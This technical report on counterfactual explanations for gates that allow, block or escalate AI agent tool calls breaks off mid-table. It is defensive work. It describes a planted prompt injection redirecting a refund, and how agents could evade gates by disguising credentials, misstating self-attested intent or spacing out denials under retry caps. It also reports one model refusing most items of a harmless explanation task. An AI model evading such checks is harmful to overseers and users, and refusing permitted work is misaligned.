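# Minimal counterfactual explanations for allow, block and escalate decisions on agent actions

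## Gates on agent actions and the explanations they can give

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can read files, send email, run programs or move money on someone's behalf. Models misread instructions and sometimes follow ones that a stranger has planted in a web page or document. Many operators therefore place a gate between the agent and the software it controls, which checks each proposed action before it runs and returns allow, block or escalate. A counterfactual explanation of such a decision states how the request would have had to differ for the decision to differ. It is minimal if every change it names is necessary for the new decision. Much of the thinking about such explanations concerns decisions about people, such as refused loans, and their use for agent gates is newer.

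### From tool call to decision

A language model by itself produces only text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools with a description of each. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. A host program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. A sample in the AWS guide *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* calls a refund tool with an order number, an amount of 450 and the reason "Defective product". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts even harmless lookups as tool calls that need checking. It points out that reading a sensitive file and sending an email may each be permissible even when reading the file and then sending the email is not.

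The gate acts after the model has written the call and before the host runs it. If the gate allows the call, the host runs it unchanged. If the gate blocks it, the host does not run it, and the agent receives a message instead of a result. If the gate escalates the call, it waits until a person decides on it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a project's setup notes to a new contractor. The notes contain a password, and the contractor's address belongs to a public mail service. The agent writes a call to send an email with the notes attached. If the gate allows the call, the password leaves the company. If the gate blocks it, the agent has to find another way or give up. If the gate escalates it, the user reviews the pending email and decides whether to send it.

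The gate decides by reading fields, which are recorded properties of the request such as the tool, the recipient or the user's role. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) presents GlassGate, a research gate that reads ten fields. Three describe the call's tool, scope level and target domain. Three more flag personal, financial or credential data in the content. The rest record the caller's role and level of authorization, the call's declared intent, and the number of previous violations. One GlassGate rule, which fits the password email, blocks a call when the payload contains credentials, the destination is public or unknown, and the tool is an outbound channel such as email.

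A gate's position determines which fields it can read. A gate close to the model has access to much of the information about the task, but it misses calls that reach the tool by another route. A gate at the email service is hard to bypass, but according to Surapani and colleagues it may receive only a valid access token and an external recipient. This limits explanation as well as enforcement, because a gate cannot cite the user's instruction as a reason if it never received it.

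### Three kinds of gate

GlassGate checks nine fixed rules over fields in order, and the first match decides the outcome. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a commercial product, also uses fixed rules, but their order does not matter. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the rules can test who is calling, which tool, and with which inputs, and the gate blocks any action that no rule permits. In AWS's sample denial, the agent receives an error with the reason "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)." An agent that had tried to email the password would learn from this message that no rule permitted the email, but not whether the password or the address was the problem.

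Rules can also depend on the history of a session. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-line rule that blocks an action when it sends data outside, carries a secret, and depends on untrusted input. The paper's system, FORGE, returns structured feedback to the agent with each denial. If that rule were the only one and the default were to allow, the email to the contractor would go out as long as no untrusted text had influenced it, but GlassGate would block it. So two gates of the same kind can make different decisions about the same email, and an explanation that is true of one gate may be false of the other.

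A language model can also judge actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network. When an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, a second agent can review it in place of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that reads a compact transcript and the exact request, under a policy that aims to stop actions such as sending credentials to untrusted destinations. If the reviewer denies the action, the main agent receives the rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue with a materially safer alternative, or stop and ask the user. The rationale is more informative than AWS's error message, but it is model output, whereas a matched rule records the computation that produced the verdict.

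Denials under this arrangement are rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer path after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

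Mixed gates combine rules and a model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, applies them in sequence. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the user's allow, ask and deny rules apply first, routine reads and edits then pass automatically, and a classifier model reviews most of the remaining actions. After a block, the agent usually receives the name of the rule the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", but no written explanation.

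In MetaPermit, a research system by Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), the model answers five questions about every call with values from a fixed list, and fixed rules determine the verdict. The questions include whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the user's request justifies the arguments. In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but a note that an attacker named Eve has planted in the transaction records redirects the money to Eve. The model marks the recipient as misaligned with the request, and a rule blocks the transfer. The agent then receives a warning as a tool result and retries with Bob's account, and the refund goes through.

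Models are used as judges partly because escalating to people had become less effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment it describes, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may exaggerate the classifier's advantage somewhat, but hardly enough to account for a gap that large.

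Model judges also make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, with an earlier version of the classifier, the full pipeline blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorized. Users have grounds to dispute a wrong block, and other people may have grounds to complain about a wrong allow.

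### Who receives the explanation

At least six parties might receive an explanation of what happened to the password email, and they want different things from it.

- The agent can use an explanation to finish its task, or to see that it cannot. With a bare denial, agents often repeat the call. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a test of formally verified gates, one small model made about 1.9 attempts per denied action without feedback and 1.4 with it.
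- Its user wants the notes to reach the contractor, and wants to know whether the block was a mistake. Surapani and colleagues trace a blocked external email through to a readable record, from which the user may approve the call once, narrow its scope or confirm the denial.
- The operator, the organization that runs the agent and sets its rules, is looking for faults in the gate. Repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the organization's infrastructure, Anthropic advises, and an administrator can fix that by listing trusted services.
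- A third party may have suffered from the action. If the gate lets the email through and the password opens a customer database, the customers have reason to ask about an allow decision, and they were never part of the session. Surapani and colleagues place the people whose data a task touches at the same level as its users, as people who should be able to contest it afterwards.
- An auditor needs a record to check against the policy months later. Arunkumar and colleagues hold that the log entry should name the facts that forced the decision and leave out the rest.
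- An attacker wants to know what to change. In Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, a safety benchmark, simulated hostile users write each new message in light of the agent's last response. One such user starts with a harmless request for a sales summary and works up to claims of managerial approval. The refusals there come from the agent itself, but a gate's denial message would serve the same purpose.

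Explanations meant for users or the agent may also help an attacker. He may have a user account, or he may have planted text that the agent has read, in which case feedback to the agent also reaches a process he partly controls. An operator who writes denial messages to help honest users therefore cannot assume that only they will read them.

### The loan example

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. In their example, an applicant was refused a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and she would have received an offer if it had been £45,000. In general, such an explanation gives the values of the variables that led to the result, along with other values that would have led to a different result if everything else stayed the same. Ideally, the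 change in values is as small as possible.

A counterfactual explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to publish it. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and see what to change to get a better result in future. They wanted explanations for favourable decisions as well as refusals, which for a gate would include allow decisions. They also noted that one reason lenders give for withholding details is that people might use them to game the system.

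For the password email, a counterfactual could say that the gate blocked the call because the recipient's domain was public, and would have allowed it if the domain had been the company's own. Other counterfactuals may be equally true. GlassGate's credential rule applies only when three conditions hold at once, so it also stops applying if the file contains no credentials or the tool is not an outbound channel. Whether the call then passes depends on the seven other blocking rules, which Arunkumar and colleagues wrote to overlap. Wachter and colleagues expected that a decision could have several counterfactuals, and thought that giving a diverse set would often help more than giving only the closest one.

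People also read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account, and learns that her balance was too low. She will naturally assume that a balance above the suggested figure would also work, and that a small change elsewhere would not matter. Neither has to be true for a complex model. One can check such assumptions by reading the rules if a gate uses a short list of them, but not if it uses a language model as judge.

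### How agents differ from loan applicants

An agent can act on a counterfactual within seconds. The denial arrives as a tool result in the middle of the task, and the model's next output can be an altered call to the same gate, under the same rules. Most loan applicants who are told they would have been approved with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would need years to raise it, and by then the lender may have changed its model.

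Retrying also takes an agent almost no effort, whereas a loan applicant has to fill in the forms again and wait. Anthropic considers this an advantage because a mistaken block leads to "a single retry" instead of ending the session. But an agent can also try variations until one passes, so vendors cap the number of denials. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 consecutive denials or 10 within the last 50 reviews, and OpenAI explains that any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count. An agent that mixes in acceptable requests can therefore collect nine denials in a window of 50 without reaching either limit. GlassGate counts prior violations, which can also give failed attempts a consequence if the rules use that count.

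A lender can check a loan applicant's stated income against payslips, but much of what a gate reads comes from the agent, and often nobody checks it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a sample rule that permits a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the quantity and product types in its call. Surapani and colleagues warn that a gate can end up relying on "attributes produced by the very model it governs".

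Some fields the agent writes are easier to abuse than others. The agent chooses an email's recipient but cannot misstate it, because the message goes to whatever address the field contains. It can, however, declare its intent as "routine onboarding" even when that is false. Fields like declared intent are self-attested, meaning that the checked party can set the value whether or not it is true. Designers have tried to keep such fields from influencing the decision. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and two of MetaPermit's five fields depend only on the user's request.

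If a counterfactual names a self-attested field, the agent can get a different decision by changing what it wrote there. If it names the password in the file, the agent may remove the password, which is the rule's purpose, or disguise it so that the gate no longer detects it. This raises two questions. Do counterfactual explanations give users, operators and affected people what they need to contest a gate's decisions? And do they teach agents, and the attackers behind some of them, to pass the gate while still causing the harm it exists to prevent?

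## Minimal counterfactuals and minimal sufficient reasons

Whether a counterfactual helps someone contest a decision or helps an agent get around it depends first on which explanations of the decision are true. If a gate applies fixed rules to a finite number of fields, one can determine this exactly by listing every set of fields that forced the decision and every set whose change would have altered it. Either list determines the other.

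### Definitions

Let F be the set of fields that a gate reads, each with a finite list of possible values. A request x gives each field one value, and the gate is a function g that assigns a decision g(x) to every possible request. Suppose for now that the gate only allows or blocks.

A set of fields S is sufficient for the decision g(x) on a request x if g(x′) = g(x) for every request x′ that has the same values as x on S. S is a minimal sufficient reason if it is sufficient and no proper subset of it is.

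A set of fields C is a counterfactual set for x if changing only fields in C can change the decision, meaning that some request x′ agrees with x on every field outside C and g(x′) ≠ g(x). C is minimal if no proper subset of it is a counterfactual set. A minimal counterfactual explanation consists of a minimal set C and new values for its fields that change the decision.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) treat minimal sufficient reasons and minimal counterfactuals, which they call abductive and contrastive explanations, as answers to different questions. A minimal sufficient reason answers "Why did the gate block this email?", and a minimal counterfactual answers "Why did the gate not allow it?" The values in a sufficient reason must lead to the same decision for every request that shares them, whereas a counterfactual needs only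 one request with a different decision.

### A blocked email under GlassGate's rules

GlassGate, the research gate with ten fields, is small enough for a reader to check these definitions by hand. There are 124,416 possible requests, and it blocks 54.6% of them. Arunkumar and colleagues gave it eight blocking rules and a ninth that allows everything else. The gate applies the first rule that matches the request. Since the first eight rules all block, their order affects which rule fires but not the decision.

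One of their worked examples resembles the password email. The tool is email.send, the domain is public.web, and the content contains credentials and personal data but no financial data. The scope level is read. The caller is an analyst with no authorization, a declared intent of "destructive" and two prior violations. This report calls this request the read-scope email, and the same request with the scope level set to write the write-scope email.

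| Rule | Matches when | Read-scope email | Write-scope email |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, block | content has credentials; domain is public.web or unknown.xyz; tool is email.send, http.post or files.write | matches | matches |
| R2, block | tool is payments.transfer; authorization is not elevated | no | no |
| R3, block | intent is destructive; role is not admin; tool is files.delete, files.write or db.write | no | no |
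| R4, block | authorization is none; scope is write or admin | no | matches |
| R5, block | content has personal data; intent is external_share; domain is not internal.corp | no | no |
| R6, block | two prior violations; scope is admin | no | no |
| R7, block | role is intern; intent is bulk_export; content has financial data | no | no |
| R8, block | domain is unknown.xyz; scope is write or admin | no | no |
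| R9, allow | no earlier rule matched | not reached | not reached |

The read-scope email matches R1 and no other blocking rule. R1 tests the tool, the domain and the credentials flag. Those three fields are sufficient, because any request that emails credentials to public.web matches R1, whoever sends it and for whatever purpose. Each field is also necessary, because the gate would allow the same email if it had no credentials, if the domain were internal.corp, or if the tool were one that no rule mentions. So the email has exactly one minimal sufficient reason, consisting of tool, domain and credentials.

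The same three changes are its single-field counterfactuals. The gate would have allowed the request without the credentials, with a different domain, or with a different tool.

Not every new value lifts the block, though. If the domain changes to unknown.xyz, R1 still blocks the action. Of the eleven other tools, R1 also blocks http.post and files.write, R2 blocks payments.transfer because the caller has no authorization, and R3 blocks files.delete and db.write because the declared intent is destructive. The gate allows the other six. An agent that learns only that the tool was the problem, and picks another at random, therefore has a 5 in 11 chance of being blocked again.

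The request also has features that look suspicious but did not affect the decision: the personal data, the missing authorization, the destructive intent and the two violations. Because the rules overlap, a blocked request has 3.55 such distractors on average. Someone reading the raw log entry might well guess the wrong cause.

The definition of a minimal counterfactual is slightly stricter than requiring that no change can be dropped. Suppose the tool had been payments.transfer and the caller's authorization had been elevated. The gate would have allowed that request, and both changes are needed, since R2 blocks the payment without elevated authorization and R1 blocks the email even with it. But changing only the tool, to a different one, would also have been enough. Because the definition is in terms of sets of fields, it rules out the pair of tool and authorization, as the tool by itself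 is already a counterfactual set.

### How reasons and counterfactuals determine each other

Changing a set of fields can alter a decision exactly when the set includes at least one field from every minimal sufficient reason. This is why the read-scope email has three fields in its reason and three single-field counterfactuals. If a set C shares no field with some minimal sufficient reason, changing C leaves all the fields of that reason at their current values, so the decision stands. Conversely, if no change to the fields in C can alter the decision, the values of the fields outside C force it. Those fields therefore contain a minimal sufficient reason, which shares no field with C.

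A hitting set of several sets shares at least one element with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal counterfactual sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons, and vice versa. They derive this from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis. A field therefore gives a single-field counterfactual exactly when it occurs in every minimal sufficient reason.

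The write-scope email shows what happens when no field does. It matches R1 as before, and it matches R4 because the caller has no authorization and asks for write scope. Either rule would block it without the other. The email therefore has two minimal sufficient reasons, one made up of tool, domain and credentials and the other of authorization and scope, and they have no field in common. So no single change is enough. If the user removes the credentials, R4 still blocks the email, and if the user obtains elevated authorization, R1 still blocks it. A counterfactual needs one field from each reason, which makes three times two, or six, minimal pairs:

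- credentials and authorization
- credentials and scope
- domain and authorization
- domain and scope
- tool and authorization
- tool and scope

The rule table confirms all six. Each combines one of three changes (no credentials, internal.corp as the domain, or a tool that no rule mentions) with either elevated authorization or read scope. Every such combination makes R1 and R4 fail. R2 and R3 fail because of the tool, R5 and R7 because of the intent, R6 because the scope is not admin, and R8 because the domain is not unknown.xyz.

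There cannot be a third reason. Every GlassGate field has a value that satisfies none of the conditions on that field, such as read for the scope, internal.corp for the domain or elevated for the authorization. If a set of fields omits at least one field from each matching rule, the omitted fields can take these values, and the gate allows the resulting request. A blocked GlassGate request therefore has one minimal sufficient reason for each blocking rule it matches.

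*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) counts 67,876 blocked requests in GlassGate, of which 24,308 have two or more reasons. For those, changing only the fields in one correct reason leaves the request blocked 70% of the time. A log entry that names R1 for the write-scope email would be accurate, but the gate would again block a user who acted on it. The paper counts each possible request once, so the shares in real traffic could be quite different.

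### Fewest fields and lowest cost

A decision usually has several minimal counterfactuals. For GlassGate's blocks, this follows from the duality. If a decision had only one minimal counterfactual, each field in it would be a sufficient reason by itself. But every blocking rule tests at least two fields, so every block has at least two minimal counterfactuals. Ignatiev and colleagues found the same when they trained ensembles of decision trees on six public datasets and listed every explanation for every case. The average case had about 2 minimal counterfactual sets in a dataset of online loans, 12 in a dataset of incomes and 67 in a dataset of German credit applicants.

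Someone has to choose among the minimal counterfactuals, and asking for "the smallest" does not determine which one. If the write-scope email instead goes to unknown.xyz from a caller with elevated authorization, R4 no longer matches, but R8 does. The reasons are then tool, domain and credentials (from R1), and domain and scope (from R8). Changing the domain is enough, since both reasons contain it. Changing credentials and scope together, or tool and scope together, also meets the definition of minimal because neither change in the pair is enough without the other, although each pair changes more fields than necessary.

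If the user wants the notes to reach a contractor outside the company, the one-field counterfactual is a poor choice because sending the email to internal.corp defeats the purpose. Removing the password and asking for read scope changes two fields, but the user may lose nothing by it. If each field is weighted by how much changing it would hurt the user, say 10 each for the domain and the tool and 1 each for the credentials and the scope, this two-field change has the lowest total weight, 2.

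*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three easily confused quantities. Distance measures how different two requests are, cost measures the effort of getting from one to the other, and sparsity concerns how many fields change. The nearest counterfactual is the x′ that minimizes the distance to x subject to g(x′) ≠ g(x), and a limit on the number of changed fields can be added as a separate condition. Distance is normally the same in both directions, but cost may differ. The survey's example is that spending money is easier than saving it. For an agent, giving up elevated authorization is presumably easier than obtaining it.

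The choice of measure matters more when some fields are numerical. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025), a method for explaining single actions of agents trained by reinforcement learning, adds up the differences in numerical fields and counts 1 for every other field that changes. If a gate read the amount of a refund in dollars, a reduction from $450 to $400 would count as fifty times as large as a switch to a different recipient. Wachter and colleagues had avoided this by dividing each difference by how much the variable typically varies in the population. That corrects for units, but a different recipient may still be the one change the user cannot accept.

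If each changed field adds a fixed positive amount to a counterfactual's distance from the original action, the closest counterfactual is always minimal, because removing an unnecessary change reduces the distance. If the amount depends on the new value, small changes to two fields may add less distance than a large change to one. Recourse concerns which changes an agent or its user can make, and this can't be determined from a distance measure.

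### What a counterfactual guarantees, and why allows need longer reasons

A counterfactual set guarantees only that some new values for its features would change the decision if everything else stayed the same. An agent that retries a call may change other parts of it too, since it writes the whole call again.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a stronger kind of counterfactual explanation. It lists the fields that change, with their new values, and the fields that must keep their old values, which are called the support. Every request that matches these values gets a different decision from the original, whatever values its other fields have. They prove that one can build such an explanation from any minimal counterfactual by finding a minimal sufficient reason for the altered request's new decision.

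Without credentials, the read-scope email is allowed, and the minimal sufficient reason for that decision has four fields: no credentials, tool email.send, scope read, and the intent as declared. The stronger counterfactual is therefore that the gate would have allowed this email without the credentials as long as the tool, scope and declared intent stayed the same, whatever the values of the other six fields. If the agent removes the password but also restates its intent as external_share, which would accurately describe an email to a public address, R5 blocks the email because it still contains personal data.

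Explaining why the gate allows the cleaned email takes four fields, while explaining why it blocked the original takes only three. Allows generally take more fields to explain because a reason for an allow must fix at least one failed condition in each of the eight blocking rules, so that none of them can match. Fixing the two or three conditions of one matching rule is enough to force a block. One field can serve for several rules, as the read scope does for R4, R6 and R8. Even so, Arunkumar and colleagues report three to six fields in reasons for allows, compared with two or three in reasons for blocks.

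Counterfactuals for an allow can be very short, because one rule is enough to turn it into a block. The cleaned email has four single-field counterfactuals. It would match R1 if it contained credentials, R2 if the tool were payments.transfer, R4 if the scope were write, and R5 if the intent were external_share. These counterfactuals help people harmed by an action that the gate allowed. If the file did contain a password that the gate's detector missed, the full reason for the allow would list the credentials flag alongside three other fields. The counterfactual would show that the gate would have blocked the email with only that flag changed, which points directly to the detector.

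### Three outcomes

Many gates can also escalate. In a hypothetical variant of GlassGate, R4 escalates instead of blocking and everything else stays the same. The gate still blocks the write-scope email because R1 comes first. If the user removes the credentials, R1 no longer matches but R4 does, so the gate escalates the email to a person. Switching to a harmless tool or an internal domain has the same effect. The user still needs to make one of the six pairs of changes for the gate to allow the email outright.

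One change is enough to get from block to escalate, and two are needed to get from block to allow. The phrase "the minimal counterfactual" therefore has no definite meaning here until someone names the target decision. A user who hears only that the decision would have been different without the credentials may expect the email to go out once they are removed, but it will be held for approval. Elashkin and Grumberg accept any other action as a counterfactual, which suits a developer who wants to know how stable a choice is. For a gate's users, it is safer to follow Karimi and colleagues, who replace the condition g(x′) ≠ g(x) with g(x′) = t, for a chosen target t, when there are more than two outcomes.

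The duality also needs care because the 2020 theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues relates reasons for a decision to changes that lead to any other decision. In the variant, the only minimal sufficient reason for blocking the write-scope email is the one from R1, and its minimal hitting sets are the three single fields that lead to escalation rather than to an allow. Treating block and escalate as a single decision, "not allow", recovers the allow counterfactuals. That decision has two minimal sufficient reasons, from R1 and R4, and their minimal hitting sets are the six pairs.

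With three outcomes, the order of the rules also affects decisions. Suppose a message without credentials goes to unknown.xyz with write scope. If the caller has elevated authorization, R8 blocks the message. If the caller has no authorization, R4 comes first and escalates it to a person. A correct counterfactual for the authorized caller is therefore that R4 would have escalated the message if the caller had had *less* authorization. No operator would want that, and the counterfactual shows the fault in one sentence. Moving R4 behind the other blocking rules fixes it.

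### The deletion algorithm

For a handful of rules one can read the reasons off a table. The deletion algorithm finds a minimal sufficient reason without access to the rules, as long as something can test whether a given set of fields is sufficient. In GlassGate, a program can do this by running the gate on every request that agrees with the original on that set. The algorithm starts with all ten fields, which are sufficient by definition, and tries to remove each one in turn. For the read-scope email it proceeds as follows:

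1. It releases the tool and holds the other nine fields. Among the twelve possible requests are some that the gate allows, so the tool stays.
2. It releases the scope. R1 blocks every resulting request, so the scope goes.
3. It releases the domain. A version addressed to internal.corp gets through, so the domain stays.
4. It releases the personal-data flag, which makes no difference, so the flag goes.
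5. It releases the credentials flag. A version without credentials gets through, so that flag stays.
6. In the last five steps it releases the financial-data flag, the authorization, the role, the intent and the prior violations. All five go.

Tool, domain and credentials remain after ten tests. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that sufficiency is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when fields are added. So if removing the tool in the first step left an insufficient set, every subset of that set is also insufficient. The algorithm therefore needs only one pass, because it never has to retest a field it has kept.

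The order in which the algorithm tries to drop fields determines which reason it returns. For the write-scope email in the same order, it drops the tool first, because R4 would block the email with any tool. It returns scope and authorization, without the credentials. If it starts with the authorization instead, it returns tool, domain and credentials. Both reasons are correct, but each leaves out the problem the other identifies. An operator who logs one reason per denial is therefore choosing, perhaps without noticing, which correct reason people see.

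The deletion algorithm does not always find the smallest reason. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) gives separate procedures for minimal and smallest explanations, and treats minimal ones as more relevant in practice because smallest ones take more computation. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' comparisons, the deletion algorithm's answers for the 64 GlassGate requests had on average 0.27 more fields than necessary.

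A similar procedure finds counterfactuals for a named target. It starts with all fields free, then returns each in turn to its original value if the target decision remains possible. For the write-scope email in the three-outcome variant, with the fields in the same order, this gives credentials and authorization if the target is allow, and credentials alone if it is escalate. In the 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding one minimal counterfactual may take only a logarithmic number of tests, while every known method for finding one minimal sufficient reason needs at least a linear number in the worst case.

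### Can a language model find the reason?

An operator might prefer to let a language model write the explanations, even for a gate with fixed rules. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether models can find a minimal sufficient reason by experimenting with the gate. The model received one request, the decision, and the possible values of each field, but not the rules. It had thirty turns before it had to give a final answer. In each turn, it could submit an altered request to get the gate's decision, or name a set of fields to check whether that set was sufficient. Scoring required no judgment, because a program had already computed every minimal sufficient reason and an answer counted as exact if it matched any of them.

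A simple heuristic serves as the baseline. It changes one field at a time and cites every field whose change alters the decision. It gave the exact reason for 52% of the requests, and its answers were sufficient equally often. By the duality, the fields it finds are those that all minimal sufficient reasons share. The heuristic therefore finds the whole reason when there is only one, but when there are several, it finds too few fields to make up any of them, and for the write-scope email it finds none.

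The researchers gave 120 requests to three commercial models with their reasoning modes switched off. Claude Haiku 4.5 was exact on 58%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 50% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 16%. A common mistake was citing one field too many. Adding an instruction to remove any field whose removal leaves the set sufficient raised Haiku to 75% and Flash-Lite to 43%, but Sonnet only to 51%.

Sonnet's score is poor evidence of its ability to find reasons. In 55 of the 120 episodes, it twice replied in prose when the test required a fixed format, and the test program recorded an empty answer. When it did give an answer, it was exact 92% of the time without the instruction and 94% with it. In the read-scope email, one of its failures, it found that removing the credentials or changing the domain would change the decision, but that credentials and domain were not sufficient. It then tried adding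 personal data, but it never varied the tool by itself and ended without an answer.

Claude Opus 5 declined most of the requests because it treated them as a security task. It was exact on all 21 that it answered, but those had shorter reasons than average, and Haiku and Sonnet were each exact on 76% of the same requests. A perfect score on such a small, easy sample is weak evidence that Opus would have done as well on the rest.

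The team also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on records of the deletion algorithm running and, for comparison, trained a second copy on successful attempts by Opus and Sonnet. They tested both copies on 64 GlassGate requests and on three public access policies that neither had been trained on. The table gives the share of exact answers. All the language models received the additional instruction in these runs.

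| Explainer | GlassGate | Public policies |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion algorithm | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2,000 algorithm records | 92% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, 148 algorithm records | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B, 148 records of Opus and Sonnet | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B without training | 0% | 8% |

The small model's lead over Haiku on GlassGate could be due to chance, since the test had only 64 requests. Its drop from 92% on GlassGate to 48% on unfamiliar policies is more informative. Its answers on those policies were still sufficient 94% of the time, but they often included unnecessary fields. The model had learned a fixed routine of ten tests, one for each GlassGate field, and copies trained this way ran ten tests even on a policy with three fields. A copy trained on public policies also transferred poorly, scoring 92% on those policies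 and 28% on GlassGate.

Reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from the exact reasons, did not help either. With the first version of the reward, the model learned to pad its answers with extra fields, because a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. With a corrected reward, accuracy on the 64 GlassGate requests rose from 53% to 56%, a difference well within chance variation, and in a second run with the same settings it fell to 6%.

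An operator whose gate is a short list of rules would gain little from any of these models, since the deletion algorithm gets every case right in ten tests. It is uncertain how far the models' scores carry over to other gates, because GlassGate is a single handwritten policy and the team trained only one size of student. The scoring also depends on a program that can run through every possible request, so the method only works for gates whose fields take values from short, fixed lists.

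## When a language model supplies the fields or the verdict

A language model that reads a transcript and returns a verdict, like OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, has no short list of fields to vary, and it may return a different verdict for the same request. One can still change the input and check the new verdict, but the resulting counterfactual is an estimate.

### What changes when the input is text

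Suppose a model judge blocks the password email after reading the conversation, the attached notes and the call. That text isn't divided into fields. A field could be a word, a sentence or a fact, and each choice could give a different smallest change. A small edit, such as deleting the label "password:" in front of the secret, might change the verdict even though the secret would still leave the company. There are also far too many possible texts to try them all, so a search can find a short edit that works but can't show that no shorter one exists.

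Verdicts may depend on wording as well as content. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models, which score the safety of a chatbot's replies from 0 to 1. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so it labelled the second refusal unsafe. A language model rephrased many replies, and the study counted how often at least one rephrasing changed a reply's label. This happened for less than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently scored as safe, but for 36% to 75% of those confidently scored as unsafe, depending on the guard. In a gate, a change from unsafe to safe turns a block into an allow. The rates may be somewhat too high, because a small model both wrote the rephrasings and checked that they kept the meaning. Training the guards to score rephrasings alike cut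 their average rate of label changes by 45% to 81%.

Repeated runs on the same text can disagree too, because a model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution. How often they disagree depends heavily on the task. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model judge compared the answers of two closely matched models, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed when the same comparisons were run again. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had admitted to leaving work incomplete, with eight runs on each of 774 cases. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of the cases. Neither figure transfers to a gate, so an operator has to measure how often its own gate's results change between runs.

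*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that to find out what a model might have answered to a different input, one should run it on that input. Let p(x) be the probability that the gate allows request x. If the gate blocked x, the probability that it would have allowed x′ instead is then p(x′), which can be estimated by running the gate on x′ many times. An earlier method reuses the random draws of the original run. It needs access to the model's sampling process, and it favours answers close to the original, which Beckers considers a drawback when the purpose is to find a change that leads to a different answer.

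The original request needs repeated runs as well. If the gate allows the unedited email in 40% of runs, a single allow after an edit is weak evidence that the edit mattered. A well-supported explanation would give both rates, for example 40% with the password and 95% without it. Estimating the rates precisely takes many runs. After 20 allows in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Finding the more common verdict takes fewer runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability.

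### Asking the model for the counterfactual

An operator could skip the search and ask the model what would have changed its verdict. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can answer such questions about themselves. They chose three prediction tasks with so few possible inputs that they could collect a model's prediction for every one:

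- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 inputs)
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs)
- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs)

After each prediction, the model had to revise the input so that it would have predicted the opposite. One prompt asked only for a revision. Another asked for the smallest possible revision and explained how to measure its size.

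A revision was valid if the same model made the opposite prediction for it in a fresh conversation. To measure minimality, the researchers calculated each revision's distance from the original input by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging over all features. Raising a house from one floor to four, the maximum, and changing nothing else gives a distance of 1/4. A valid revision's excess distance is its distance from the original input minus the distance of the nearest input that gets the opposite prediction. A minimal counterfactual has an excess distance of 0.

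They tested seven models, among them Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table gives averages over the seven.

| Task | Any revision: valid | Any revision: excess distance | Smallest revision: valid | Smallest revision: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
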